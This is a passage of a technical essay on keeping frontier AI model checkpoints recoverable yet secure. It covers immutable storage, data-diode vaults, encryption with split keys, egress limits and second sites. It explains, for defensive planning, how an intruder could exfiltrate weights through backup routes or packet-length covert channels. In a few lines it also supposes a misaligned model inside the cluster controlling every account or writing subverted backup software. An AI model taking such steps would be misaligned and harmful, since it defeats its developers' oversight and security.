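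The same ministry source said that the other 95 destroyed systems had backup data, online or offline. Their recovery times were still poor, though their recovery points may have been good. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports figures from a lawmaker's office showing that none of the 96 had a standby server ready to take over, and that only 4.3% of systems at the site had one. A developer whose checkpoints survived in a vault while its chips burned would be in a similar position, because it could restore the model but would have nothing to run it on.

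### Kyoto: deletion by a backup program

Kyoto University lost data in December 2021 because of a faulty software update, not a fire. The update came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had supplied the university's supercomputer. The Stack reported that a script meant to delete only old log files then deleted almost all files more than ten days old. HPE accepted "100% responsibility".

The script ran from 17:32 on 14 December until 12:43 on 16 December, about 43 hours. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reported that 14 research groups lost about 77 TB, or 34 million files. Four of these groups could not recover their files from backups.

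Erasure coding would not help here, because the storage system carries out a valid command to delete a file by deleting every piece of it. Checkpoints would also be unusually exposed to this error. The script spared recently updated files, but nobody updates a checkpoint after it is written. The script would have deleted every checkpoint more than about ten days old, including any that the developer was keeping in case it discovered an old intrusion.

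### Ransomware and the right to delete

Unlike Kyoto's script, which deleted files by accident, ransomware gangs delete them deliberately. Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust* reports that 96% of organisations hit by ransomware in the previous two years said the attackers had targeted their backup data at least once. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* cites similar figures from the security company Sophos, with 94% of victims saying that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups and 57% of those attempts succeeding. If each targeted victim faced one attempt, slightly more than half of all victims had their backups compromised.

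Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, based on an early 2024 survey of 2,974 ransomware victims, found that organisations with compromised backups were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom as those whose backups were intact. Their total recovery bill was eight times as high.

Newer surveys conflict on whether recovery is improving. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 56% of attacks encrypted data, and 66% of those victims used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia found only 39% of victims had recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57%. Both can be true, since an organisation may restore from backups and still lose a lot of data. Companies that sell security or backup products paid for all of these surveys,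 so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But the finding that attackers target backups is very likely right, because it fits their incentives.

The usual defence is an immutable copy, which is locked against changes and deletion until a set date. Some products let a senior administrator lift the lock. Others allow no exceptions but rely on the system clock, so an intruder who can move the clock forward can make the lock expire. Omdia calls storage absolutely immutable only if the lock holds even against attackers who have an organisation's credentials. In its survey of 700 managers for Object First, which sells such storage, 93% called absolute immutability critical and 16% said they had it.

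Given that definition, the right to delete copies has to lie outside the cluster's administration. An intruder with an administrator's account can do whatever the administrator can, including deleting copies, shortening the locks on future ones, stopping the backup jobs and reformatting the drives. Sophos found in 2026 that 79% of ransomware attacks started with an attempt to steal login details or the use of details already stolen. Among the victims whose attackers used stolen credentials, 97% had multi-factor authentication in place somewhere.

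A safer arrangement lets the cluster add new copies to the backup storage but not read, change or delete existing ones. Different staff run that storage, using accounts that the cluster's login system does not control, and two of them must approve any early deletion. Thiergart and colleagues already call for dual authorisation of critical operations on protected models, and early deletion of backups would naturally be one of those operations. Blocking reads also helps against theft, because an intruder in the cluster cannot use the backup storage to collect earlier models.

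Recent tests of AI models make it harder to assume that no intruder will take over the cluster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a way in, but it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The simulation had no active defenders, which a frontier developer would have, but models are improving quickly. The first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network did so only in April. A developer should plan its backups assuming that an intruder, or a misaligned model working inside the cluster, may one day control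 every account there.

Immutable copies have drawbacks. If a developer locks one full checkpoint a day for 30 days and stores it with the ten-plus-four code, the locked copies take up 588 TB. An intruder who can add copies can fill the storage with junk that nobody can remove, so the storage needs a quota. The locks also make deliberate deletion harder. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends both immutable backup storage and a way to delete models and keys irretrievably. A developer can have both if it encrypts the locked copy and destroys the key when it wants the copy gone.

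### A vault inside the perimeter

Immutable storage in the main data hall can still burn. A vault in another building on the site protects against both fire and intruders, provided the two buildings share as little as possible. The Strasbourg data center fire suggests looking for distance or a fire wall with its doors kept shut between the buildings, automatic extinguishers, and no battery rooms next to the drives.

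The simplest vault is offline. Staff connect a set of drives, copy the checkpoint, disconnect the drives and lock them away, so an intruder on the network cannot reach them. However, the recovery point is only as recent as the last copy, and the drives are exposed while they are connected.

A one-way link, often called a data diode, avoids the manual work. It is an optical fibre with a transmitter only at the cluster's end and a receiver only at the vault's end, so data can enter the vault but nothing can come back along the fibre. An intruder in the cluster can send the vault anything but cannot read what it holds, and cannot delete old copies as long as the vault's software stores everything that arrives as a new copy. The vault also cannot confirm receipt or request missing parts, so the sender adds redundant pieces, usually with an erasure code, and staff at the vault compare checksums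 to see whether the file is complete. At 10 gigabits per second, a 14 TB checkpoint arrives in a little over three hours.

The draft SL5 standard forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, so the choice of building for the vault matters. If the vault belongs to the same enclave, a cable can feed it, but any cable that leaves the secure area has to run in a protected conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. If the vault is a separate enclave, staff have to carry larger transfers across the campus on encrypted drives.

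A vault is also a compact target for thieves, because its drives hold complete models and a bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out. The SL5 draft would require people to enter such an area in pairs, and guards can search them as they leave. To restore a model, staff choose a copy from before the fire or intrusion, connect the drives and send the data to the cluster. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes.

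### Which losses these copies survive

The table shows whether a usable checkpoint survives each event if the developer relies on only one layer. It assumes the coded pieces are in four well-separated buildings, the immutable storage is in the main data hall, and the vault is in its own building.

| Layer | A machine fails | The power fails | The main building burns | An intruder controls the cluster | The whole site is lost |
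|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in memory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Erasure-coded storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Immutable storage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Separate vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first four columns cover nearly everything that goes wrong in practice. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a developer would need the memory copies alone about eight times a day. Since none of these layers counts against the egress limit, there is little reason to leave any of them out.

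The last column includes a flood across the campus, an armed attack, and a trusted employee who can enter every building. A long power cut or an order to close the site would leave the copies intact but unavailable, as in the undamaged buildings at Strasbourg. More copies on the same site would not help with any of these.

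## Encrypted copies elsewhere, with the keys kept apart

A model can survive the loss of its whole site only if the developer keeps a copy somewhere else. Encryption makes this cheap because the developer doesn't have to rely on the storage provider to keep the model secret. The developer encrypts the checkpoint before it leaves, rents ordinary commercial storage for the encrypted version (the ciphertext), and keeps the key in a third place, so that a fire at the main site destroys neither the copy nor the key.

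But encryption doesn't make a checkpoint smaller, so regular encrypted backups are practical only if they are allowed a higher transfer rate than other outbound traffic. That exception is hard to make without letting a thief send out stolen data at the same rate.

### How the encryption works

Backup systems usually use two layers of keys. The software in the enclave first compresses the checkpoint, because ciphertext looks like random noise and can't be compressed. It then generates a data key, which is a random 256-bit number, and encrypts the checkpoint with a symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. RAND calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights from level 2 of its scale upwards. One processor core can encrypt several gigabytes a second, so if each of 2,000 machines encrypts its own 7 GB share,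 encryption takes a few seconds. The software also attaches a short tag to each chunk of ciphertext, which is used later to check whether anyone has altered that chunk.

Next, the software passes the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The module encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that it holds. The software then erases the unwrapped data key and sends the ciphertext to the storage company. The wrapped key, which is about 40 bytes long, can go with the ciphertext or into a separate store.

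The second layer lets the developer change the master key by re-wrapping 40 bytes per checkpoint instead of encrypting 14 TB again. Every checkpoint also has its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only one checkpoint.

To restore the model, staff at a new site download the ciphertext and load the master key into another module, which unwraps the data key. The egress limit applies only to outbound data, so the download takes a few hours over a fast link. An isolated network has no such link, so staff there would have to carry the ciphertext in on drives.

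### What the storage company and the thieves get

The storage company can't read the encrypted files, but it can see the size and time of each upload. A 28 TB upload suggests a model with about two trillion parameters, and the upload dates show when training started and stopped. Padding the files and uploading on a fixed schedule hides most of this. The company can still lose the copy, delete it or return an older version. An older version still has valid authentication tags, so the developer needs its own record of the latest checksum to detect the substitution.

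A thief who copies the ciphertext learns no more than the storage company does. Trying every key is hopeless because there are about 10^77 of them. But the thief can keep the ciphertext indefinitely and wait for a key to leak.

Anyone with the ciphertext, the wrapped key and the master key can decrypt the whole model. A thief who steals only the master key can't read anything, but needs just one more break-in to get the rest, at a storage company the developer chose for its price. Encrypting the backup doesn't protect against an intruder who can already read the unencrypted weights inside the enclave.

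Egress limits rely on the large size of the weights, and encryption also gives up that advantage. A master key is 32 bytes long, so it fits on a slip of paper and passes through any practical egress limit at once. After the ciphertext has left the site, the developer has to guard this key instead of terabytes of weights. At level 4, RAND calls for the key to the weights to be generated inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, and never stored anywhere else. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat theft of cryptographic keys together with theft of weights when they discuss building construction.

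### Why encrypted traffic can't have a free pass

If the developer exempts encrypted traffic from the outbound transfer limit so that backups can leave at full speed, an intruder in the enclave can encrypt the weights with their own key and send them out by the same route. Without the keys, nobody can distinguish good ciphertext from random data, so a device at the boundary can't determine whether a stream contains last night's backup or stolen weights.

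Labels don't solve this, because the intruder can copy the header and wrapped key from a real backup. If the developer gave the boundary device the data keys so that it could decrypt and inspect each backup, a machine at the edge of the site could read every checkpoint, and its software would have to determine whether 14 TB of numbers was a genuine checkpoint.

### Four remedies

The best remedy is to have a separate device at the boundary encrypt everything that takes the fast route, using a key that no machine in the enclave has. Even if an intruder has already encrypted the weights with their own key, the device adds another layer that only the developer's key holders can remove. RAND's level 4 requires traffic between the protected area and the outside world to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code, and a device that only encrypts could meet that requirement.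 Its design should also be simple enough for people to check completely, in case a misaligned model wrote the backup software on the inner side.

This makes the device a target. If its random number generator is weak, an attacker may be able to guess the keys. Using two devices in series, from different suppliers, would reduce this risk, and Thiergart and colleagues already require such pairs on links between sites.

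An intruder might also leak data through details the device leaves visible, such as packet lengths. If the intruder can choose between two lengths, each packet carries one bit to anyone watching the line. A 14 TB backup in packets of about 1,500 bytes needs roughly 9.3 billion packets, enough to leak 1.2 GB. After about 430 backups, the leaked data would total 0.5 TB, the size of a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form. The device can prevent this by sending packets of one fixed length at a fixed rate.

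Another remedy is to restrict the fast route to a single destination, so that a thief also has to break in there or tap the line on the way. If the destination is ordinary cloud storage, a stolen password or a bribed employee may be enough to get in. The restriction helps much more if the destination is also a guarded site.

The developer can also fix the time and size of each upload, for example by opening the route every Sunday for exactly 14 TB. This stops an intruder from sending extra data, but one who controls the backup software can replace the 2 TB of 16-bit weights with weights encrypted under their own key. The upload is still the right size, and a test restore can succeed because the software can recalculate the missing weights by rounding the 32-bit master copy.

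Finally, two or more people can approve each release. At level 3, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights, and allows no more than 20 people to make copies. This protects against a single rogue employee or a stolen account. But the approvers can't see what the ciphertext contains, so they might approve a well-disguised theft.

To let the approvers check an encrypted checkpoint, a second machine run by a different team can encrypt the same checkpoint independently. Encrypting the same data with the same key and settings always produces the same ciphertext, so the approvers release the file only if the two checksums match. An intruder would have to control both machines to get a different file approved. Staff could do this for a weekly backup, but not for the 155 checkpoints a day that a large training run might write.

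Only encryption at the boundary still works if the intruder controls every machine in the enclave. The other three remedies are useful additions because they limit how much an intruder can send if the device fails.

Strict versions of the egress limit would rule out sending encrypted copies over a network. For level 4, RAND suggests a hardware cap of around 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections. For 2 TB of weights that is 100 GB a year, so one encrypted copy would take 20 years. At level 5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave an isolated network by any route, except when weights are moved through a special kind of security module. Without that exception, the weights would take 40 months and a full Adam checkpoint more than 23 years. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if every other defence has failed. A fast route for ciphertext can't meet that standard,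 because it makes the model's safety depend on a key.

### Who holds the keys

The master key has to survive the same disasters as the ciphertext. If the only module that holds it is destroyed with the main site, the off-site copy can never be decrypted. But every spare copy of the key gives a thief another chance to steal it. Threshold secret sharing reduces this tradeoff by splitting the key into n shares. Any k of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

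For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12, so 11 becomes 0 and 15 becomes 4. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 4 and 8, and each custodian gets one of them.

The first and third custodians can recover the secret together. The height rises by 8 over two steps, so the slope is 4. One step back from the first share gives 0 − 4 = −4, which wraps around to 7, the secret. The second custodian alone knows that the line passes through height 4 at x = 2. Exactly one slope fits this share for each of the eleven possible secrets, so the custodian has learned nothing about which one is correct. Ordinary arithmetic would not hide the secret as well, because a share's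 size could give a hint.

To require three shares, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line. To require k shares, the formula is f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. For a 256-bit key, the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number slightly larger than 2^256, and each share is about as long as the key.

Each place should hold fewer than k shares, so that a thief there can't rebuild the key, and no more than n − k, so that a fire there leaves enough shares to recover it. If any three of five shares are enough, both rules allow at most two per place. The same reasoning applies to people, since a manager who can order three custodians to hand over their shares effectively holds the key. RAND's level 5 includes personal protection for people who handle sensitive material, and key custodians would be obvious candidates.

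Developers can create the master key at a key ceremony, a scripted event in front of witnesses. A hardware security module that has never been on a network generates the key, splits it and writes each share to a smart card. The custodians seal their cards in tamper-evident bags. Before anyone relies on the key, three custodians load their cards into a second module and decrypt a test file, which would expose a faulty card. The key should be whole only inside a module. If the custodians rebuilt it on a laptop, anyone who had compromised the laptop could copy it.

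ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has held such ceremonies since 2010 for the key that secures the top of the domain name system. In February 2020 it had to postpone one because the lock on a safe failed. A developer's recovery time likewise includes getting three people and their cards to a working module, which may take longer than the download.

When a custodian leaves, the developer can issue new shares of the same key. But any three of the old shares can still reconstruct the key, so staff have to collect and destroy the cards that hold them.

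### Destroying a copy by destroying its key

The developer can't be sure that a storage company has erased every copy of a file. If the backup is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes all copies of the backup unreadable, including those on forgotten drives or in storage that doesn't allow deletion. If a wrapped key (one encrypted with a master key) is stored with the ciphertext, anyone who can use the master key can still decrypt the backup until the master key is destroyed. To delete one checkpoint and keep the others, the developer should use a separate master key for each group of checkpoints it may want to delete.

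An attacker can also make a backup useless by destroying key shares. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, destroying three leaves only two, and the model can't be recovered from the backup even if all the ciphertext survives. The key cards therefore need protection from sabotage as well as theft.

### What an irrecoverable key would mean

RAND's requirements for level 5 include an "irrecoverable key policy (barring alternative access or key retrieval systems)". This makes sense as a defence against theft, since a thief can use any spare route to the key. Taken strictly, though, it rules out most arrangements for keeping keys off site, because custodians hold shares so that somebody can retrieve the key after the modules are gone.

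The strict reading seems closer to RAND's wording, though a developer might argue that the policy bars only bypasses, such as an administrator's override, and that a quorum of custodians is the backup's only normal means of access. Level 5 also includes everything from level 4, where the key to the weights exists only inside a trusted execution environment. If a fire destroyed that hardware, it would destroy the key too. The developer could not decrypt an off-site copy encrypted under that key and would have to train the model again.

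Commercial storage also conflicts with RAND's level 5 because that level requires all copies of the weights to be in an isolated environment. Encrypting a copy doesn't exempt it, since RAND already requires every stored copy to be encrypted from level 1 onward. An encrypted copy in commercial storage could fit level 3, which allows cloud storage on a network dedicated to sensitive data, but it would be hard to reconcile with level 4, which keeps weights in physically separate setups.

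RAND puts security well ahead of availability at this level, and its report on securing weights does not cover planning for availability. In a separate list of security controls for model weights, RAND does call for regular backups in secure locations. It gives preventing theft as one reason, which is odd because a backup helps with recovery but gives thieves another copy to target.

A developer can follow the strict policy and still recover from a disaster if it already has two protected devices running. The second device generates its own key internally, and the first sends it the weights, encrypted so that only the second can decrypt them. Each key stays inside the device that made it. If a fire destroys the first device, the second can still decrypt its copy. But the second device needs the same protection as the first, so this arrangement amounts to a second secure site.

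RAND's proposed security module for AI models would limit recovery further. It would hold the whole model and let people run and fine-tune it, but would never output the weights. A spare module could therefore replace a lost one, but the developer couldn't use it to load the model onto a new training cluster.

### Spreading the data so that no place has a usable copy

A developer can also divide the checkpoint itself among several locations. Erasure coding alone isn't enough, because in its usual form some pieces are plain sections of the original file. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many large models consist partly of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one token.

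Shamir's method works on whole files as well as keys. A thief with too few shares learns nothing from them, even with unlimited computing power. But each share is as large as the checkpoint, so five shares take up 70 TB. The developer can reduce the outbound traffic by generating some of the shares outside. If three shares are needed to recover the checkpoint, the first two can be random data, which staff bring into the site. The software then calculates the other three from these two and the checkpoint, so only 42 TB has to leave.

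Encrypting first takes much less space. The software encrypts the checkpoint, uses erasure coding to split the ciphertext into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it, and splits the key into shares using Shamir's method. Each location gets one 4.7 TB piece of ciphertext and one key share.

An all-or-nothing transform, which Ronald Rivest proposed in 1997, removes the need for a separate key. The software encrypts the checkpoint with a random key, calculates a checksum of the entire ciphertext, combines the key with that checksum and appends the result. Recovering the key requires the checksum, which can only be calculated from the complete ciphertext. The software then erasure-codes the package into five pieces, so that someone needs any three of them to read the model.

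The table compares these methods for a 14 TB checkpoint and five locations, any three of which can restore it.

| Method | Total size | Time to leave at 100 GB a day | What a thief at two locations can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure coding alone | 23.3 TB | 233 days | Up to two-thirds of the checkpoint |
| Encryption with shared key | 23.3 TB | 233 days | Nothing, unless the cipher fails |
| All-or-nothing transform | 23.3 TB | 233 days | Nothing, unless the cipher fails |
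| Shamir's method on the whole file | 70 TB | 700 days, or 420 with two shares generated outside | Nothing |

The all-or-nothing transform restores some of the protection that comes from a model's size. A thief can't skip the optimizer state or take only the rounded weights, so they have to collect a full 14 TB from three places, compared with 0.5 TB for a 4-bit copy. There is also no 32-byte key for a thief to steal or the developer to lose. But the pieces are safe only if no single account controls three of the locations.

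None of these methods makes a backup fit within an egress limit, because the pieces together are larger than the checkpoint. Encryption at the boundary also protects less without separate keys, because an intruder who sends stolen weights out through the backup route can read them after breaking into three storage companies.

### How long the encryption has to last

A thief who has copied the ciphertext can keep it until the encryption can be broken. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data to unlock after AI breakthroughs mature. A model's commercial value will probably fade within a few years as competitors catch up, but a model that can help people build weapons may need to stay secret for much longer.

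The symmetric cipher is the safest part of the system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found almost entirely on its own. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version of AES-128, which uses 128-bit keys, with 7 rounds instead of 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it requires the encrypted versions of 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker. A stolen 14 TB checkpoint contains only about 2^40 blocks, none of which the thief chose. AES-256 has 14 rounds, and although a large quantum computer could reduce the search for its 256-bit key to about 2^128 steps, that is still far out of reach.

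Public-key cryptography, which locks data with a public key and unlocks it with a private one, is more exposed. It is convenient for backups because the boundary device needs only the public key, which an intruder who captures the device can't use to open earlier copies. But the private key can in principle be calculated from the public one, and the only protection is that the calculation should take too long. If someone finds a faster method, a thief with an old backup can unwrap its data key and read the model, however strong AES is. Destroying the private key wouldn't help, since the thief could still calculate it.

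A recent discovery has made this risk more pressing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner.

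The statement doesn't establish that RSA, or any other particular method of wrapping keys, is unsafe. Public-key algorithms are the most likely to be affected, because the recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces public-key methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA has also told organisations to inventory their public-key algorithms. The statement doesn't indicate a weakness in AES, but it doesn't explicitly rule one out.

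Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects the discovery to remain a national security matter and does not think criminals will be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). This is less reassuring for AI developers than for bank customers, because states are the most capable attackers developers have to plan for.

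Unrelated results have also raised concern about the post-quantum standards. In late November, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for problems related to those behind ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for protecting keys. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the advantage appears only for versions of these problems far larger than those in use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calculates that the new attack would need vastly more computation against today's standards than the best known attacks. The group expects improvements soon, though it is unclear whether they will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

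CIRG also advises using the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Both are easy for backups because wrapping a key takes almost no time compared with sending 14 TB. The developer can use the largest version of ML-KEM and combine it with a second scheme, so that a thief has to break both.

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends planning for faster changes in cryptography, and CIRG wants systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. Replacing a scheme protects future backups but does little for a copy already stolen, because the thief still has the old wrapped key even after the developer re-wraps its data keys.

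A developer can avoid public-key wrapping with a chain of symmetric keys. The boundary device encrypts the first checkpoint with a random key, runs that key through a one-way function to get the next key, erases the old one, and repeats this for every checkpoint. Custodians hold shares of the first key, from which they can calculate all the others. An intruder who captures the device can calculate the keys to later checkpoints but not earlier ones. But the developer can't destroy the key to a single checkpoint while the first key exists, so it would have to start a new chain, with another key ceremony, for each group of checkpoints it may want to delete separately.

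## A second secure site

A second site, built and guarded to the same standard as the first, can hold a checkpoint that is ready to use. The developer doesn't need to give encrypted files to a storage company, and it can recover without gathering key custodians from several cities. A private link connects the two sites, using optical fibre that the developer owns or leases for its own use and encrypting devices at each end.

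If the backup has a fast route between the two sites, the egress limits apply only to data leaving the pair. An intruder at the first site can send the weights along that route at full speed, but they arrive in another guarded building with its own egress limit. To get them out, the intruder has to defeat that limit, or tap the fibre and break the encryption. The developer has to defend two buildings and a cable instead of one building.

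### How fast the link has to be

Sending S bytes in t seconds requires a link of 8S/t bits per second. A full Adam checkpoint of 14 TB is 112 trillion bits, so moving it requires about 31 Gbit/s to finish in an hour or about 1.3 Gbit/s to finish in a day. The table gives the speeds for a model of one trillion parameters. The first column of speeds is for a transfer time of 9.3 minutes, the interval between checkpoints that MLCommons derived from Meta's Llama 3 run.

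| Contents | Size | In 9.3 minutes | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 29 Gbit/s | 4.4 Gbit/s | 0.19 Gbit/s |
| Resumable checkpoint, Muon | 10 TB | 143 Gbit/s | 22 Gbit/s | 0.93 Gbit/s |
| Resumable checkpoint, Adam | 14 TB | 201 Gbit/s | 31 Gbit/s | 1.3 Gbit/s |

Real links need slightly more capacity, because packet headers and resent packets use some of it. Even so, an ordinary 100 Gbit/s link could carry every third Adam checkpoint of such a run. It could also carry the 16-bit weights in under three minutes, so nobody can rely on noticing a theft over this link in time to stop it.

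### Immediate and delayed copying

With synchronous copying, the software counts a checkpoint as saved only when both sites have it. With delayed copying, it saves the checkpoint at the first site and sends the copy while training continues.

Distance, the usual objection to synchronous copying, barely matters for checkpoints. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so the round trip to confirm a write takes at least 1 ms for a site 100 km away and at least 10 ms for one 1,000 km away. A bank's database becomes slow if it waits this long after each of many thousands of small changes. A checkpoint is a single large write that takes minutes or hours to transfer, so an extra 10 ms is negligible.

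Bandwidth is the bottleneck for checkpoints. If training stopped until 14 TB had crossed a 31 Gbit/s link, every checkpoint would idle the whole cluster for an hour. Delayed copying avoids this in exchange for a slightly older recovery point. If each transfer takes an hour and the next begins at once, the newest complete copy at the second site is between one and two hours old. If each takes a day, the copy is between one and two days old, so a disaster would destroy at most 2% of the work in a 100-day run. Synchronous copying would reduce the loss to the few minutes since the last checkpoint, but few developers would be willing to leave their chips idle for that.

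Both methods copy mistakes if the second site mirrors the first. A synchronous mirror repeats a deletion almost immediately. A delayed mirror gives staff some time to intervene, but a day may not be enough. The script that deleted Kyoto University's files ran for about 43 hours, so a mirror one day behind would have started deleting its copies before the script finished.

The second site should follow the same add-only rule as immutable storage at the main site, and its own administrators should decide when to remove old versions. How long the site has to keep those versions depends on how long corruption can go unnoticed.

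### What the SL5 draft allows

Thiergart and colleagues allow their isolated network to span several facilities, including offices in other cities, with encrypted links between them. Their draft requires two encryptors from different suppliers on each link, following the "Rule of Two" that the NSA applies when commercial products protect classified data. They suggest that NSA-certified encryptors may be preferable to the commercial standard they otherwise require if the US government cooperates.

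But a developer cannot send checkpoints over these links at full speed, because the ban on direct network connections between weight enclaves also applies to enclaves at different facilities. Data could still leave one enclave, cross the wider network and enter another, but only as fast as the first enclave's outbound limit allows. A developer can therefore still use a second site, but has to send checkpoints there by courier on encrypted media. A courier who delivers one full checkpoint a day moves as much data as a 1.3 Gbit/s link.

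The draft is this strict because it treats as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against states, even with several validated encryptors in series. A state can tap a cable anywhere along hundreds of kilometres, and it can try to tamper with the encryptors before delivery. The draft also requires enclave traffic to run in protected conduit, which is practical across a campus but would be hard over such distances.

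The draft also leaves open how to provide spares for encryptors that fail closed, so that a broken device blocks all traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. Suppose a link has two encryptors in series at each end, and each works 99.9% of the time. If failures are unrelated, all four work 99.6% of the time, and the link is down about 35 hours a year. In theory, a second chain of four in parallel would cut this to about 8 minutes. In practice, one faulty update or expired key could stop both chains, and an attacker would have eight devices to target instead of four.

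An outage of a few hours only makes the off-site copy a little older. Deliberate outages are more worrying, because an attacker who can make the encryptors shut down can stop the copying days before destroying the main site. Staff at the second site should therefore treat a missing checkpoint as a possible attack.

### Sites that already train together

The SL5 draft would keep weights off long-distance links, but large AI companies are building faster ones. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that joins its Fairwater data centers so that they can train a single model together, for OpenAI among others. The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft says it separated them because no single location offers enough land and power.

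*multicluster training*, a set of notes on the practice, quotes a Microsoft executive who said the company's AI network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. At that speed, 2 TB of weights would transfer in 0.04 seconds. According to the notes, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, though separate clusters can share a site.

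Whether joint training also produces a backup depends on how the software divides the work. In data-parallel training, each group of chips works on different data with its own complete copy of the weights, so every site with at least one whole group has all the weights. But the software often saves memory by dividing the optimizer state among the groups. If it splits the optimizer state across sites, losing one site destroys part of it, and the developer has to go back to a stored checkpoint.

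A method from Google keeps the sites more independent. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Each "learner", a separate group of chips, trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The learners send pieces of their models to a central program, rather than exchanging results after every step, and the program merges the pieces and sends the result back.

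The team's technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), describes experiments in which the software divided the model into 24 pieces and merged each piece once every 24 steps. Because merging is this frequent, if a learner drops out, the others lose little more than its most recent steps and keep training. A learner that returns after a long absence copies its state from another learner. In simulations of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system of eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that can shrink when chips fail and grow back when they recover.

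For a developer with one learner at each site, this would make both the recovery point and the recovery time very short. However, the simulations covered failing chips, and the loss of a whole site is a harder case. The central program holds the merged model and some optimizer state of its own. If it runs entirely at the destroyed site, the remaining learners have to rebuild the merged model from their own slightly different copies. The paper also compares model quality only for models of up to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

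Experts disagree about how far such methods will go. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre is technically feasible. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, expects distributed computing to supplement the largest clusters but not replace them. Microsoft's investment supports Epoch AI's view that the largest runs can extend beyond a single campus, although Microsoft relies on very fast links, while Google uses slow ones sparingly.

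Even Google's method sends far too much for a strict egress limit. In Douillard's simulated comparison, it needed 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. The lower rate is still about 9 TB a day, ninety times the example limit of 100 GB. The traffic also consists of pieces of the model, so anyone who could decrypt it would soon have all the weights.

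Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make training across sites infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and couriers carry the updates between them each day. This would also give the developer a new off-site copy every day.

### Copies that serve customers

A released model often already has copies at other sites. Anthropic's Claude models run on both Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft plans to use its Fairwater sites and the rest of its worldwide fleet both to train models and to serve customers. If a fire destroys the training site, the weights survive wherever else the model is running, and many customers may not notice.

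These copies are incomplete backups. A serving site doesn't need the optimizer state or the 32-bit master copy, and it may hold only a version of the weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. A properly protected site also has an egress limit, so sending the weights back could take weeks, though staff could fetch them on drives. The software that installs a new version at every site can usually remove the old one too, so someone with one stolen administrator account may be able to delete every copy.

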